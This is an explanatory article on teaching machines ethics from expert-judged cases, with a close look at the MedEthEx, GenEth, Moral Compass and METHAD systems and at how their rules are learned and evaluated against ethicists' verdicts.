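# Teaching AI ethics from judged cases: curated scenarios and expert-endorsed answers

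## What does it mean to teach a machine ethics from judged cases?

Teaching ethics from judged cases is one way to make an artificial intelligence (AI) system behave ethically. People collect descriptions of situations that call for an ethical decision, ask ethicists, an ethics committee or some other panel to judge each one, and train the system until its answers match the judgements. They hope the system will also answer well in situations that nobody has judged.

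The method belongs to machine ethics, a field between computer science and moral philosophy that aims to "implement moral decision-making faculties in computers and robots" (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006). *Why Machine Ethics?*, the paper that gives this description, also points out that engineers are very good at building systems for well-specified tasks, but moral behaviour has no clear specification. Judged cases are attractive because they can stand in for the missing specification, much as thousands of labelled photographs stand in for a definition of a cat.

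Researchers have tried this at very different scales. MedEthEx, a program from the mid-2000s, worked from a few ethicists' verdicts on medical dilemmas. *Have a break from making decisions, have a MARS* (2021) lists it among the systems that learn from examples. Later projects gathered huge numbers of judgements from the general public, and developers now use curated scenarios to adjust large language models.

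### From a bedside to a trained program

In an invented hospital case, a woman of sixty has a bacterial infection in her blood and refuses the antibiotics that would very probably cure her. Her doctor can accept the refusal now, or hold off and talk to her again. The hospital wants a program that advises doctors in such cases.

The builders first choose a domain, such as adults' refusals of beneficial treatment, leaving out children and emergencies. They can then take cases from the hospital's records, which gives them real situations but only those that somebody wrote down, or write their own and vary the facts on purpose.

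Next come the verdicts, and here the builders must decide whom to ask. Yu, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence*, describe two sources. GenEth, a program for analysing dilemmas, brings ethicists into the discussion. The Moral Machine, a website from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asks anyone who visits what a malfunctioning self-driving car should do, and had drawn responses from three million people. The hospital asks its ethics committee, and the first few rows of its data look like this:

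| Case | Able to decide for herself? | Danger if untreated | Committee's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | grave | accept the refusal |
| B | yes | slight | accept the refusal |
| C | no, delirious with fever | grave | do not accept it yet |
| D | partly, drowsy but answers questions | grave | do not accept it yet |

The two middle columns hold features, the facts about a case that the program receives. The verdict has to become a label, which gives the program the correct answer, here as a 1 for "accept" or a 0 for "not yet". The program receives nothing else from the committee's hour of discussion. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, a survey of 48 systems, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) point out that people must label the data consistently at this stage and describe the right properties of each case in a form that a machine can process.

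Training on such pairs is supervised learning. Write x₁ … xₙ for the cases, y₁ … yₙ for their labels, and f for a program whose behaviour depends on a set of adjustable numbers, θ. Training searches for the θ that makes the average error small:

(1/n) · Σ L(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

L is zero when the program's answer equals the label and increases with the difference between them. The formula reflects the committee's ethics through y and the builders' ethics through x, because the builders decided which facts about the woman were worth recording.

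A program could score perfectly on its training cases by memorising them, so the builders hold some cases back. Of a hundred cases, they might train on eighty and hold out twenty. If the program then matches the committee on eighteen of the twenty, its held-out accuracy is 90 per cent. This is modest evidence of generalisation, meaning performance on cases outside the training set, because the same people wrote the held-out cases and the same committee judged them. After deployment, a patient may refuse antibiotics because she wrongly believes that the hospital will bill her for them, and the table has no column for such a belief. Tolmeijer and colleagues warn of both failures: a machine may learn the wrong rules, or it may not reliably extrapolate to cases unlike its training data.

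A language model reads the case as ordinary prose, so it needs no columns. Its training runs in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, and picks up much of what people have written about hospitals and consent. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as two thousand cases, each followed by the answer the committee endorsed. This is supervised learning again, with the endorsed answer as the label.

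In the general form of reinforcement learning, by contrast, an agent makes decisions, receives rewards and punishments for them, and searches for the policy that earns the most reward (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*). A language model's decisions are its written answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Judged cases can be used here too, as an answer key for the grader who scores those answers.

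### Why cases?

No ethical theory is accepted by everybody, so we can't take the tidier approach of programming in the correct one. Each of the main candidates is also hard to program for its own reasons, which Tolmeijer and colleagues review theory by theory. Rules conflict, and every exception makes a rule longer. A system that maximises well-being needs a measure of well-being, and a different measure can give a different answer. Virtues are hard to infer from single actions. The case of the woman with the infection raises the first two problems. A duty to respect her choice conflicts with a duty to save her life, and adding up the consequences would require a number for what having her refusal honoured is worth to her.

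People sometimes agree more easily on particular cases than on the principles behind them. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin worked on the staff of the US National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects, which drew up guidance for medical and psychological research in the 1970s. In his account, retold in *The Value of Consensus* (Benjamin, 1995), the eleven commissioners usually agreed even on quite detailed recommendations, but they justified their agreement with different principles, the Catholics citing Catholic ones and the humanists humanist ones.

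Questionnaire evidence points in a similar direction. *The four principles* measured how much weight people gave to principles of medical ethics in the abstract. They gave avoiding harm twice as much weight as any other principle, but their weights did not predict what they chose in concrete scenarios. The scenarios may not have set the principles against each other sharply enough, a limitation noted in the study, so the result is only suggestive. Still, it gives anyone who wants a machine to decide as people do some reason to ask people about cases directly.

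Toulmin's story is one insider's recollection of one body, and Benjamin describes another committee that failed to agree on a case similar to the woman's. A hospital ethics committee was drafting a policy on blood transfusions for Jehovah's Witnesses, who refuse them on religious grounds. Its members agreed that adult Witnesses could generally refuse a lifesaving transfusion, but they disagreed about whether a pregnant Witness had the same right. Some held that she did, while some physicians regarded the fetus as a second patient and would not accept her refusal. After two years and numerous reversals, the committee gave up on a policy for these patients, described the competing principles, and left the decision to patient and clinician. A committee this divided can't supply a label for a machine that learns from agreed verdicts, unless someone forces it to choose one.

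### Casuistry and reflective equilibrium

Reasoning from settled cases has long been called casuistry. A casuist sets out the circumstances of a case, identifies the maxims that bear on it (short rules such as "tell the truth"), and compares it with paradigm cases, which have generally accepted solutions. *Ethical analysis in HTA of complex health interventions*, a guide to assessing health technology, gives these steps in roughly this order. For the woman with the infection, one paradigm is the lucid adult who declines an operation for reasons she can explain, and another is the delirious patient who pulls out a drip. The casuist asks which of them she resembles, and whether the differences matter. Albert Jonsen and Toulmin revived the method in *The Abuse of Casuistry*, a book that grew out of their years with the National Commission. They held that moral understanding lies in recognising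 plain examples of good and evil, the kind that a small child knows at a glance. Toulmin gave the Tuskegee experiments as an example in a 2004 interview, which the US health department (HHS) recorded for an oral history of the commission. Researchers in those experiments left Black men with syphilis untreated, and he said this gave the commissioners an undoubtedly wicked case to compare harder ones with. He also credited Aristotle with seeing that small changes in context can alter a judgement. Critics reply that the comparisons are subjective, and that values may have shifted since people settled the old cases.

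Reflective equilibrium gives principles a larger part. John Rawls named the method, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* entry calls it the dominant one in moral and political philosophy. The entry defines it as the mutual adjustment of principles and judgements in the light of relevant argument and theory. Suppose the hospital's committee starts from the principle that a refusal always stands. Case C in the table conflicts with this, so the committee narrows the principle to patients who can decide for themselves. The narrower principle then conflicts with a habit of overriding lucid psychiatric patients, and this time the committee gives up the habit. Supervised learning does only half of this. It adjusts the numbers in θ until the program fits the labels, but leaves the labels unchanged, including any mistakes. People can do the other half by reviewing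 the cases where the program and the committee disagree and asking which was wrong, but someone has to add that step.

### Rules, preferences and constitutions

Colin Allen, Iva Smit and Wendell Wallach gave machine ethics its usual classification of approaches in *Artificial morality* (2005). In top-down approaches, programmers encode an ethical theory or a set of rules. In bottom-up approaches, the machine learns from examples or experience. Hybrids combine the two. Wallach and Allen used the same division to sort the field's research in their book *Moral Machines*. Training on judged cases is clearly bottom-up, but researchers disagree about how to classify reasoning by comparison with stored cases. Tolmeijer and colleagues treat it as a typical top-down technique, while *Have a break from making decisions, have a MARS* classifies it as bottom-up.

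The main advantage of hand-written rules is predictability. Yale Scientific gives the example of a care robot whose patient refuses medication. If the robot has little autonomy, its designers can foresee the situations it will meet and program the right behaviour for each. *A qualified defense of top-down approaches in machine ethics* argues that rules are preferable wherever the ethical answers are fairly uncontroversial. That seems right for case A, which one line of code could handle without a training set. Case D is harder to write a rule for, because "partly able to decide" covers too many different patients to list. Hand-written constraints can deliver what Allen, Wallach and Smit called "bounded morality", meaning inoffensive behaviour as long as every situation fits the constraints that the designers predicted.

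Developers also train chat assistants on people's preferences. A user or a paid rater marks the better of two replies to the same question, and reinforcement learning then favours replies like the ones people marked. Someone comparing two replies about the woman's refusal may pick the warmer or the longer one. In doing so they don't claim that either reply is correct, whereas committee members, who were selected for their judgement, do claim that their verdict is correct.

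A constitution, or model spec, is a document in which a developer describes the values and conduct it wants from its model. The developer trains the model on the document or on answers revised to fit it. A principle in such a document, such as "An adult who understands her situation may refuse treatment," states directly what cases A and B only illustrate. But the model would have to infer how to handle the drowsy patient in case D, which the committee has already decided.

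In practice people mix these methods. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), on a program that matches donors with patients, asked the public which features of a patient are morally relevant. This added a little theory to a system that otherwise learns from human judgements, and meant the programmers didn't have to choose the features arbitrarily. Others would have machines learn from conduct instead of verdicts. Berberich and Diepold (2018), in *The Virtuous Machine*, want machines to imitate people of good character, known as moral exemplars. They cite Aristotle's remark that practical wisdom concerns particulars, which become familiar through experience. Seeamber and Badea (2023), in *If our aim is to build morality into an artificial agent*, would also start from exemplars, but use only the actions that comply with rules fixed in advance.

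### What a label claims

A label can be descriptive, a report of what people think, or normative, a claim about what is right. If seven in ten nurses on the ward would go back and try to change the woman's mind, "most nurses here would try again" is a descriptive label, which anyone can check by asking them. "The doctor ought to try again" is normative, and the poll alone does not establish it.

Descriptive and normative labels are easy to confuse because both use the same training formula and the same accuracy figure. An accuracy of 90 per cent means that the program predicts opinion well if the labels are descriptive, but if they are normative, it means that the program is about as right as the people who supplied the answers, and the test cannot measure how right they are. Tolmeijer and colleagues contrast this with image recognition. Whether a picture shows a giraffe is a matter of objective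 fact, so the machine's classification can be checked against it, while the existence of objective moral values is in dispute.

Some builders therefore claim only to describe people's moral judgements. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), the paper on the Delphi system, calls its framework descriptive, and *Scruples* (2020), on a collection of community judgements about real-life anecdotes, cites an earlier argument that descriptive approaches may have more immediate practical value. But people's moral judgements are inconsistent, both between people and within the same person, so a learning system can at best predict a subset of them, as *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* points out. A hospital that wants advice on the woman's refusal also needs to know what it should do, not just what people think.

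A committee's verdict can be read as a record of what its members recommended or as a claim about what the doctor should do. Builders who label the verdicts "correct answer" have chosen the second reading, often without arguing for it. Unlike builders who treat the verdicts as descriptions, they need to give a reason for trusting the committee, because a program that perfectly matches a mistaken committee will repeat the mistake wherever the hospital uses it.

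## How can a program learn a rule from a few ethicists' verdicts?

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, built MedEthEx to answer almost the same question the hospital faces. When a competent adult refuses a treatment that a health worker recommends, should the worker accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind? The Andersons treat ethicists' verdicts as correct when the ethicists agree, so they train the program only on those cases. From a handful of them, the program produces a rule that a person can read and check.

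### Duties as numbers

The team's first program, Jeremy, followed a single principle, which was to produce the most pleasure overall. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) explain that the user estimates how much pleasure or displeasure an action would bring each person, from −2 to +2, and how likely that is. Jeremy multiplies each estimate by a number for its likelihood, adds up the results and picks the action with the highest total. Most ethicists reject this principle because it could permit killing one person to save five.

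MedEthEx instead uses several prima facie duties, an idea from the philosopher W. D. Ross. A prima facie duty holds unless a stronger duty overrides it. For example, a promise to meet a friend is binding, but the duty to help someone who collapses on the way overrides it. Ross listed seven such duties and left conflicts between them to intuition. Anderson and colleagues objected that people could then rationalise whatever they felt like doing, and they set out to extract a procedure for resolving these conflicts from ethicists' verdicts.

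They took three duties from a standard textbook of medical ethics: avoiding harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy. An ethicist scores both possible actions on each duty. For harm, +2 means the action will probably prevent severe harm, −2 means it will probably lead to severe harm that the worker could have prevented, and 0 means no harm is at stake. The scale for doing good works the same way but measures improvements in quality of life. On autonomy, trying again always scores −1. Accepting the refusal scores +2 if the worker believes the decision is fully autonomous, and +1 if not. A decision is fully autonomous if the patient understands enough to make it and is free enough of outside constraints, such as a lack of money, and inner ones, such as pain or irrational fear.

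In the first training case, a man refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because his long-standing religious beliefs forbid medication. Accepting his refusal scores (−2, −2, +2) on harm, good and autonomy, and trying again to change his mind scores (+2, +2, −1). The ethicists favour accepting it. Subtracting the rejected action's scores from the preferred action's gives (−4, −4, +3), and the program receives only these three differences about the case. Only the autonomy difference supports the verdict, since the other two are negative and count against it.

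| Training case | Verdict | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Refuses a life-saving antibiotic on religious grounds | accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| 2. Refuses a drug that would only ease the symptoms of a virus, after hearing false rumours about its safety | accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| 3. Refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, convinced that he has no cancer | try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
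| 4. Refuses simple surgery on a disfiguring growth, apparently out of depression | try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

The team took its verdicts only from the work of two bioethicists, Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and the intuitions of the project's own ethicist, whose views the team describes as reflecting a general consensus.

### From four verdicts to a rule

MedEthEx learns by inductive logic programming, a technique for finding a logical rule that fits a set of examples. It needs positive examples, which the rule must cover, and negative ones, which it must not. Each verdict supplies a positive example, and swapping the two actions supplies a negative one, so four verdicts give eight examples. For instance, accepting is better than trying again at (−4, −4, +3), so trying again is not better than accepting at (+4, +4, −3).

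The rule is a set of clauses. Each clause sets a minimum for each of the three differences, and one action is better than another if the differences between them satisfy at least one clause. The search starts from the most general rule possible, according to Anderson and Anderson's description of their later program in *GenEth* (2014). Here, that is a clause with every minimum at −4, the lowest difference the scales allow. This clause covers all eight examples, including the four it should exclude.

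The program then raises the minimums until no negative example gets through. Raising the one for autonomy to +3 is enough, because the negative examples have autonomy differences of −3, −2, +2 and +2. The clause still covers case 1, but it has now lost cases 2, 3 and 4, so the program adds further clauses to bring them back. MedEthEx ended with these four:

| Clause | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Autonomy |
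|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any value | any value | +3 or more |
| 2 | −1 or more | −3 or more | −1 or more |
| 3 | +1 or more | any value | −2 or more |
| 4 | any value | +3 or more | −2 or more |

Under this rule, a health worker should try to change a patient's mind if the patient's decision isn't fully autonomous and either some harm or a serious loss of benefit is at stake. Otherwise, the worker should accept the decision.

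The hospital's table had no column for a patient who refuses antibiotics because she wrongly believes that she will have to pay for them. MedEthEx can account for her mistake through the autonomy score. Her decision rests on false information, so accepting it scores only +1. The differences in favour of trying again are (+4, +4, −2), which satisfy clause 3, so the doctor should talk to her again. But the program can't discover the mistake by itself. It scores each duty from the user's answers to its questions, so somebody must already have found out why she is refusing.

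A simpler program would give each duty a weight and add up the weighted scores. Anderson and colleagues rejected this as too crude, and two of their cases show why. Let h, g and a be the weights for harm, good and autonomy. Case 1 requires that 3a > 4h + 4g. Case 3 requires that 2h + 2g > 2a, which doubles to 4h + 4g > 4a. Together these imply that 3a > 4a, which is impossible if autonomy has a positive weight. This result depends on the scale, because if accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored +12 instead of +2, a set of weights would fit all the verdicts.

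### Why four cases were enough

The dilemma has eighteen possible cases, because harm and lost benefit can each be absent, moderate or severe, and the patient's decision is either fully autonomous or not. MedEthEx used four of these cases to learn a rule that gives the ethicists' answer in all eighteen.

The program could learn from so few verdicts because, before the learning began, the ethicists had chosen the duties, decided what every number means and narrowed the options to two actions. It also helped that preventing more harm can only count in an action's favour. If the moderate harm and moderate loss in case 3 justify another attempt, then severe harm with the same loss justifies one too. This kind of reasoning settles twelve of the fourteen cases outside the training set with no further learning.

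In the remaining two cases, the decision isn't fully autonomous, and harm is at stake but no benefit. The rule favours trying again in both, because clause 3 sets no minimum for doing good. This answer is a guess, but it matches the ethicists' verdicts. Anderson and colleagues accept that their program's clauses can be somewhat speculative, and propose to revise a clause whenever a new case contradicts it.

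They also take the rule to support Ross's view that avoiding harm carries more weight than doing good, but that support depends on the guess. Another rule that fits the same four verdicts is to accept every fully autonomous decision and otherwise try again if the levels of harm and lost benefit (0, 1 or 2 each) add up to at least two. This rule gives harm and benefit equal weight. It differs from MedEthEx's in just one of the eighteen cases, the one with moderate harm and no benefit at stake. The four training verdicts give no basis for choosing between the two rules.

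Clause 1 alone decides half of the eighteen cases, so the autonomy score matters a great deal. In case 4, the man has resigned himself to life as an outcast, and his doctor attributes his refusal to depression. A doctor who saw the refusal as a settled choice would enter +2 for autonomy instead of +1, and MedEthEx would advise accepting the refusal. The hardest question in the case is probably whether the refusal is really his own, and a person must answer it before the program can start.

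### GenEth, and duties that nobody listed in advance

GenEth, the Andersons' next program, starts with no duties and builds a list of them in a dialogue with an ethicist. In *GENETH*, another paper on the program, Anderson and Anderson tested it on a dilemma closely related to the MedEthEx one. A system reminds a patient to take medicine, the patient refuses, and the system must decide whether to notify an overseer.

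In the first case, the patient will come to harm without the medicine, and the ethicist chooses to notify. GenEth infers a duty to minimise harm. In the second, the medicine would only make the patient a little more comfortable, and the ethicist chooses not to notify. Taken literally, this suggests a duty to minimise benefit, so GenEth prompts the ethicist to confirm it. The ethicist declines, and the program records a duty to maximise benefit instead. Not notifying then does worse on the only duty that applies, even though the ethicist prefers it, so GenEth prompts for what is missing and the ethicist adds respect for autonomy.

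The third case is like the second, except that the medicine would bring considerable benefit, and the ethicist chooses to notify. The two cases have identical scores on the existing scale but opposite verdicts. GenEth detects the contradiction and prompts the ethicist to change a verdict, add a feature or widen a scale. The ethicist widens the benefit scale to run from −2 to +2. The program then produces a rule from these three cases that gives the same answers as MedEthEx's. A fourth case, with a patient who doesn't respond at all, leads to another contradiction and a new duty to maximise interaction.

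GenEth improves on a table with fixed columns. When the program represents two cases identically but their verdicts differ, someone has to work out what distinction is missing. The process is also close to reflective equilibrium, since the ethicist can revise a verdict as well as the rule. But GenEth detects a missing distinction only when someone enters a case that exposes it.

From six cases, GenEth produced a five-clause rule for when a car should take over from a driver who is speeding, drifting out of lane or about to hit something. One clause makes an action preferable if it keeps the car in its lane better than the alternative, whatever else is true. Another does the same for an action that better prevents harm to people. Suppose a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a child, and taking control would steer the car back. The first clause makes taking control preferable and the second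 makes leaving the driver alone preferable, so the rule contradicts itself. The rule is consistent on its six training cases, as Anderson and Anderson claim, and they add that a rule from so few cases can't cover everything a driving system might encounter. An ethicist who thought of the case with the child could enter it and have the rule repaired.

### The Ethical Turing Test

The Andersons devised an Ethical Turing Test to check the rules against outside opinion. In Alan Turing's original test, a judge tries to tell a machine's conversation from a person's. The Andersons' version compares a machine's choice in each dilemma with an ethicist's, and the machine passes if enough of the choices match.

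Five ethicists, including the project's own, each answered 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Of their 140 answers, 123 matched GenEth's, or 88 per cent. The project's ethicist agreed with the program every time. The other four disagreed with it on three, three, four and seven questions, so 95 of their 112 answers matched, or 85 per cent. All five ethicists gave the same answer as the program on 17 of the questions, and a majority did on the other 11.

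This is decent evidence that the rules don't merely reproduce one philosopher's opinions, because four people who hadn't worked on the program mostly reached its conclusions from the written questions alone. It is much weaker evidence that the rules generalise. About 60 per cent of the questions, including all six about driving, came from the cases on which GenEth had trained, and the 88 per cent figure combines these with the new questions. The rules match the original verdicts on the training cases by construction, so the outside ethicists' answers there show only whether they agree with those verdicts. About eleven questions, across four domains, test whether GenEth can extend the verdicts to new cases.

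The test also compares only choices. If an ethicist and a program both choose to notify the overseer, they are scored as agreeing even if their reasons differ. The test also leaves out the scoring of cases, a step that mattered so much in MedEthEx. The Andersons expect to improve the result by rewording the questions so that they "more pointedly reflect the ethical features involved". This might well raise agreement by leading the ethicists to see each case in the program's terms, but it would not improve the rules.

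### Agreeing about machines

Anderson and Anderson base their method on the claim, made in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (2015), that we are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how people should treat each other. They expect ethicists to reach a consensus in many of the areas where these machines will work, including driving, eldercare and search and rescue. Where there is no consensus, they say, machines shouldn't make the decision. The abstract of the journal version, *GenEth* (2018), repeats the prediction of consensus.

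This claim is plausible. People owe each other loyalty, gratitude and forgiveness, and often disagree about how much, while a pill-dispensing robot raises few such questions. The test results also fit it. The ethicists disagreed most about refused treatment, where a health worker deals with a patient, and agreed more clearly in the three domains that the Andersons consider better suited to machines. But these are only four domains, and the machine dilemmas may simply have been easier. For example, a human passenger would also find it easy to decide to take over from a driver who is drifting across an empty road.

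Others doubt that machines are the easier subject. *Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction*, by Chen, Arkin and colleagues, starts from the lack of an agreed moral theory "to guide human behavior, let alone robots", and describes a robot that draws on cases from several ethical frameworks. The Andersons' claim is about particular cases, not theories, so this doesn't refute it, but it does mean they have to show that the agreement extends beyond the cases they picked.

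The main objection to the method is that builders who keep only the cases on which ethicists agree leave out the hard ones, and the program's success on the rest is little evidence of how it would handle those. The most contested domain in the test was MedEthEx's own, biomedical ethics, which the Andersons had chosen partly because ethicists agree more there than in other applied fields.

The Andersons argue that a machine shouldn't decide disputed cases, and that an advisory program can pass them on to its user. This policy is reasonable, but it requires the program to recognise disputed cases. A rule learned from agreed cases gives an answer for every combination of scores that its clauses cover, and the clauses don't mark the combinations on which ethicists would have disagreed. As a possible remedy, the Andersons suggest giving each clause a degree of certainty based on the size of the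 majority behind its training cases. They also point out that GenEth can help people locate a disagreement by showing whether they see different features in a case, see the same features to different degrees, or weigh them differently.

### From advice to action, and from four cases to thousands

MedEthEx only gives advice, which a person can follow or ignore. A rule that compares any two actions can also control a machine, which uses the rule to rank its possible next actions and takes the top one. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) applies this method to a simulated robot and a real one. Such a robot has to keep estimating the scores itself as its situation changes, so it can follow a good rule and still act badly because it has misjudged how much harm is at stake.

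*Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) argues that logic-based learning suits ethics because ethical rules are defaults that allow exceptions, and because inductive logic programming doesn't need huge numbers of examples. The second advantage matters because verdicts that ethicists agree on are scarce. The Andersons add that a user can trace a decision back to a clause, and from there to the cases that produced it. Researchers have also applied other methods to medical dilemmas, including the advisory algorithm that Meier, Hein and colleagues present in *METHAD*.

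In *Moral Compass*, a paper at the 2025 IJCAI conference on artificial intelligence, Aijaz, Batra and colleagues replaced the small set of agreed cases with 13,576 everyday situations from Reddit, an online forum where people ask strangers whether they have behaved badly. A language model identified the features of each case, such as the consequences of the action, the person's intention and the principles upheld or violated, and then judged the action right, wrong or grey. Eight ethicists checked the model's work on 32 of the cases. The paper reports that their opinions "aligned relatively well" with the model's, but acknowledges that so small a sample may not represent the whole collection.

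Aijaz and colleagues fairly criticise GenEth for reducing complex concepts to simple features, but their own features are not much richer. An intention is good, bad or absent, and a consequence is short-term or long-term, although the language model also provides finer numerical scores. They also describe the 2006 work as purely consequentialist, judging actions only by their results. That is true of Jeremy but not of MedEthEx, which accepts a fully autonomous refusal of treatment even when the patient will probably die.

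Moral Compass judges an action with a weighted sum, the method the Andersons had rejected. It multiplies the action's scores for consequences, principles and intention by three weights and adds the results. The action counts as right if the total is well above zero, wrong if it is well below zero, and grey if it is in between. In the paper's first example, a runaway trolley will kill either five people or one. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the total is −0.59 (wrong) for letting it kill the five and −0.23 (grey) for letting it kill the one.

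People set the weights in Moral Compass by hand, although it has thousands of cases. The first example favours consequences, on the advice of experts. The second, about a doctor who must choose between a friend and an enemy, uses weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. With those weights, letting the trolley kill the five would score −0.21 instead of −0.59. Aijaz and colleagues leave learning the weights to future work, whereas MedEthEx learned how to balance its duties from four verdicts.

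## What happened when a system was trained on ethics committees' decisions?

MedEthEx could handle only one question, about patients who refuse treatment. Hospital ethics committees also consider cases where parents want a child's chemotherapy stopped, families demand treatment that won't work, or unconscious patients have left no instructions. A group at the Technical University of Munich built METHAD (Medical Ethics Advisor) for this wider range of cases. *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (Meier, Hein and colleagues, 2022) describes how they trained it on cases from published collections. For each case, METHAD gives a number from 0 (strongly against the proposed treatment) to 1 (strongly in favour).

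### Where the answers came from

Meier and colleagues considered three sources of labels. Court judgments give definite answers, but judges weigh factors that have no bearing on medical ethics, and what is legal isn't always ethical. Surveys of the public, like the Moral Machine, can't convey enough of the detail that clinical decisions depend on. The group therefore used cases that had come before clinical ethics committees. They treat the committees' decisions as descriptive labels, adequate for a program meant to reproduce what such bodies typically recommend, and don't claim that the decisions are objectively right.

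Meier and colleagues didn't use decisions from their own hospital's ethics committee, because those might reflect regional and national habits. The bioethicist Craig Klugman makes a similar point in Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Soon Could Transform the Field of Clinical Ethics*, saying that a system built on a million records from one hospital network works as if no other records existed. Meier and colleagues took their cases from seven books published between 1989 and 2017. Using books reduces the local bias but probably adds another, since editors choose cases that are good for teaching.

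The books often suggested a solution. Where they didn't, the group's own ethics team entered the decision it thought committees would most likely make. So some of METHAD's labels are a few ethicists' predictions, and the paper doesn't report how many labels were produced this way. A real committee might have split over such a case, or asked for a fact that the book left out. The abstract of a companion paper, *A Fuzzy-Cognitive-Maps Approach to Decision-Making in Medical Ethics* (Hein, Meier and colleagues, 2022), compares the program with "the answers provided by our team of medical ethicists" and doesn't mention committees.

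### From twenty questions to one number

METHAD needs the facts of a case as numbers. After studying what committees usually discuss, the group settled on twenty questions. Many more would burden staff, and many fewer would make the program's advice too generic to use.

The user first describes the patient's present health, then answers questions about how much the treatment might lengthen the patient's life or improve its quality, how likely each gain is, and what would happen without treatment. A slider records whether the patient would rather have a longer life or a better one. Similar questions cover possible harms and the patient's willingness to risk them. The last questions, on autonomy, cover whether the patient is of age and whether she is fully, moderately, marginally or not at all able to decide. This scale would suit the drowsy patient in the hospital's case D. If a patient can't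 decide, the program asks how well any written instructions fit the present situation and how well a relative or other surrogate knows her wishes.

The answers enter a fuzzy cognitive map, a small network of named concepts with weighted connections. METHAD's map has 21 concepts, or nodes, and 54 connections. Some nodes hold facts about the case, three represent the principles of doing good, avoiding harm and respecting autonomy, and one holds the recommendation. Connections can be positive or negative. For example, being able to decide raises the autonomy node, while a loss in quality of life lowers the node for avoiding harm.

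At each step, the program recalculates every node from the nodes that feed it. It multiplies their values (a₁, a₂ and so on) by the weights of the connections, adds up the results and uses an S-shaped curve, S, to bring the total between 0 and 1:

new value = S(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …)

It repeats this until the values stop changing, and then reports the value of the recommendation node.

One of the paper's examples is a ten-year-old with leukaemia. The parents have seen the strong side effects of chemotherapy and want all treatment stopped, but the chemotherapy is highly effective and the child's prognosis is very promising. In METHAD, the large, likely gain in life expectancy raises the node for doing good, and the side effects lower the node for avoiding harm. The child's autonomy counts for less than an adult's. Suppose, with invented weights, that the ability to decide has a weight of 0.8 in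 the autonomy node and being of age has 0.4. With S as the logistic curve, a fully able adult gets S(0.8 + 0.4) ≈ 0.77, and a marginally able child, scored as one third on ability and zero on age, gets S(0.27) ≈ 0.57. The parents' view is treated as a surrogate's, and should count for more the better they know what the child wants. METHAD recommends continuing the chemotherapy, as the ethicists did.

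The ethicists on the team chose the concepts and the connections, and a genetic algorithm, a search method that imitates evolution, found the weights. It starts with many complete sets of weights, chosen at random, and keeps the sets that bring METHAD's outputs closest to the labels. It then combines these into a new generation, with occasional random changes, and repeats the process until the results are good enough or stop improving.

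Meier and colleagues chose this design as a compromise between logical rules and deep neural networks. Logical rules like MedEthEx's allow only true or false, and covering so many interacting facts would take a long, convoluted list of them. A deep neural network needs far more examples than anyone could collect here, and people can't interpret its internal nodes. In METHAD's map, an ethicist can look up the weight of a connection and object to it.

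The group also expanded its small collection by adding copies of cases with one value changed in each. If a copy differs from the original only in the patient's ability to decide, and its label differs too, the program can learn that this fact mattered. No committee had deliberated on the altered copies, so the team presumably chose those labels too.

### How often METHAD agreed

The group trained METHAD on two thirds of the collection's 69 cases and tested it on the remaining third. They did this three times, with a different division each time (threefold cross-validation). Because a genetic algorithm depends partly on chance, the group trained ten models for each division and averaged the results. An output of 0.5 or more counted as recommending the treatment.

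| Type of case | Cases | Agreement in training | Agreement in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of treatment | 11 | 100% | 92% |
| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 95% | 83% |
| Consent in minors | 11 | 94% | 81% |
| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 97% | 75% |
| Beginning of life, pregnancy and abortion | 8 | 82% | 68% |
| Futile treatment | 9 | 87% | 60% |
| Mental health | 3 | 68% | 27% |
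| All | 69 | 92% | 75% |

Agreement of 75 per cent corresponds to about 52 of the 69 cases. If these were a random sample of clinical dilemmas, the usual margin of error would put the true figure between roughly 65 and 85 per cent. They aren't a random sample, so the real uncertainty is larger. The paper doesn't report how many labels favoured treatment. If, for example, 65 per cent did, a program that always recommended treatment would score 65 per cent.

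The drop from 92 to 75 per cent is unsurprising. The training set was two thirds of the 69 cases, or 46, which is fewer than the map's 54 connections. A program with that many adjustable weights can fit its training cases partly by matching details peculiar to them.

The figures for single case types come from too few cases to support much. With three mental-health cases, each test set would contain one, and ten models would judge it. The 27 per cent then amounts to eight matching answers out of thirty, all about the same three patients. This is worse than tossing a coin, but three different cases could have given a very different figure. The gap between refusals and futile treatment is also based on few cases, eleven and nine respectively.

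The yes-or-no score also doesn't show how close each answer was to the ethicists' label. Meier and colleagues point out that an output of 0.45 counts as wrong if the label is 0.6, while 0.55 counts as right even if the label is 1. On average, METHAD's output was 0.11 away from the label in training and 0.23 away in testing. The researchers consider the results promising for a proof of concept and say that a robust system would need hundreds more cases.

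In *Clinicians Are Turning to AI Tools for Help with Ethical Decisions*, Klugman asks about the 25 per cent of cases in which METHAD and the ethicists disagreed. All of these count as METHAD's errors in the test, although the ethicists could have been wrong in some of them. Joanna Demaree-Cotton, Brian Earp and Julian Savulescu have questioned whether matching human ethicists is the right goal.

### The competent patient who refuses

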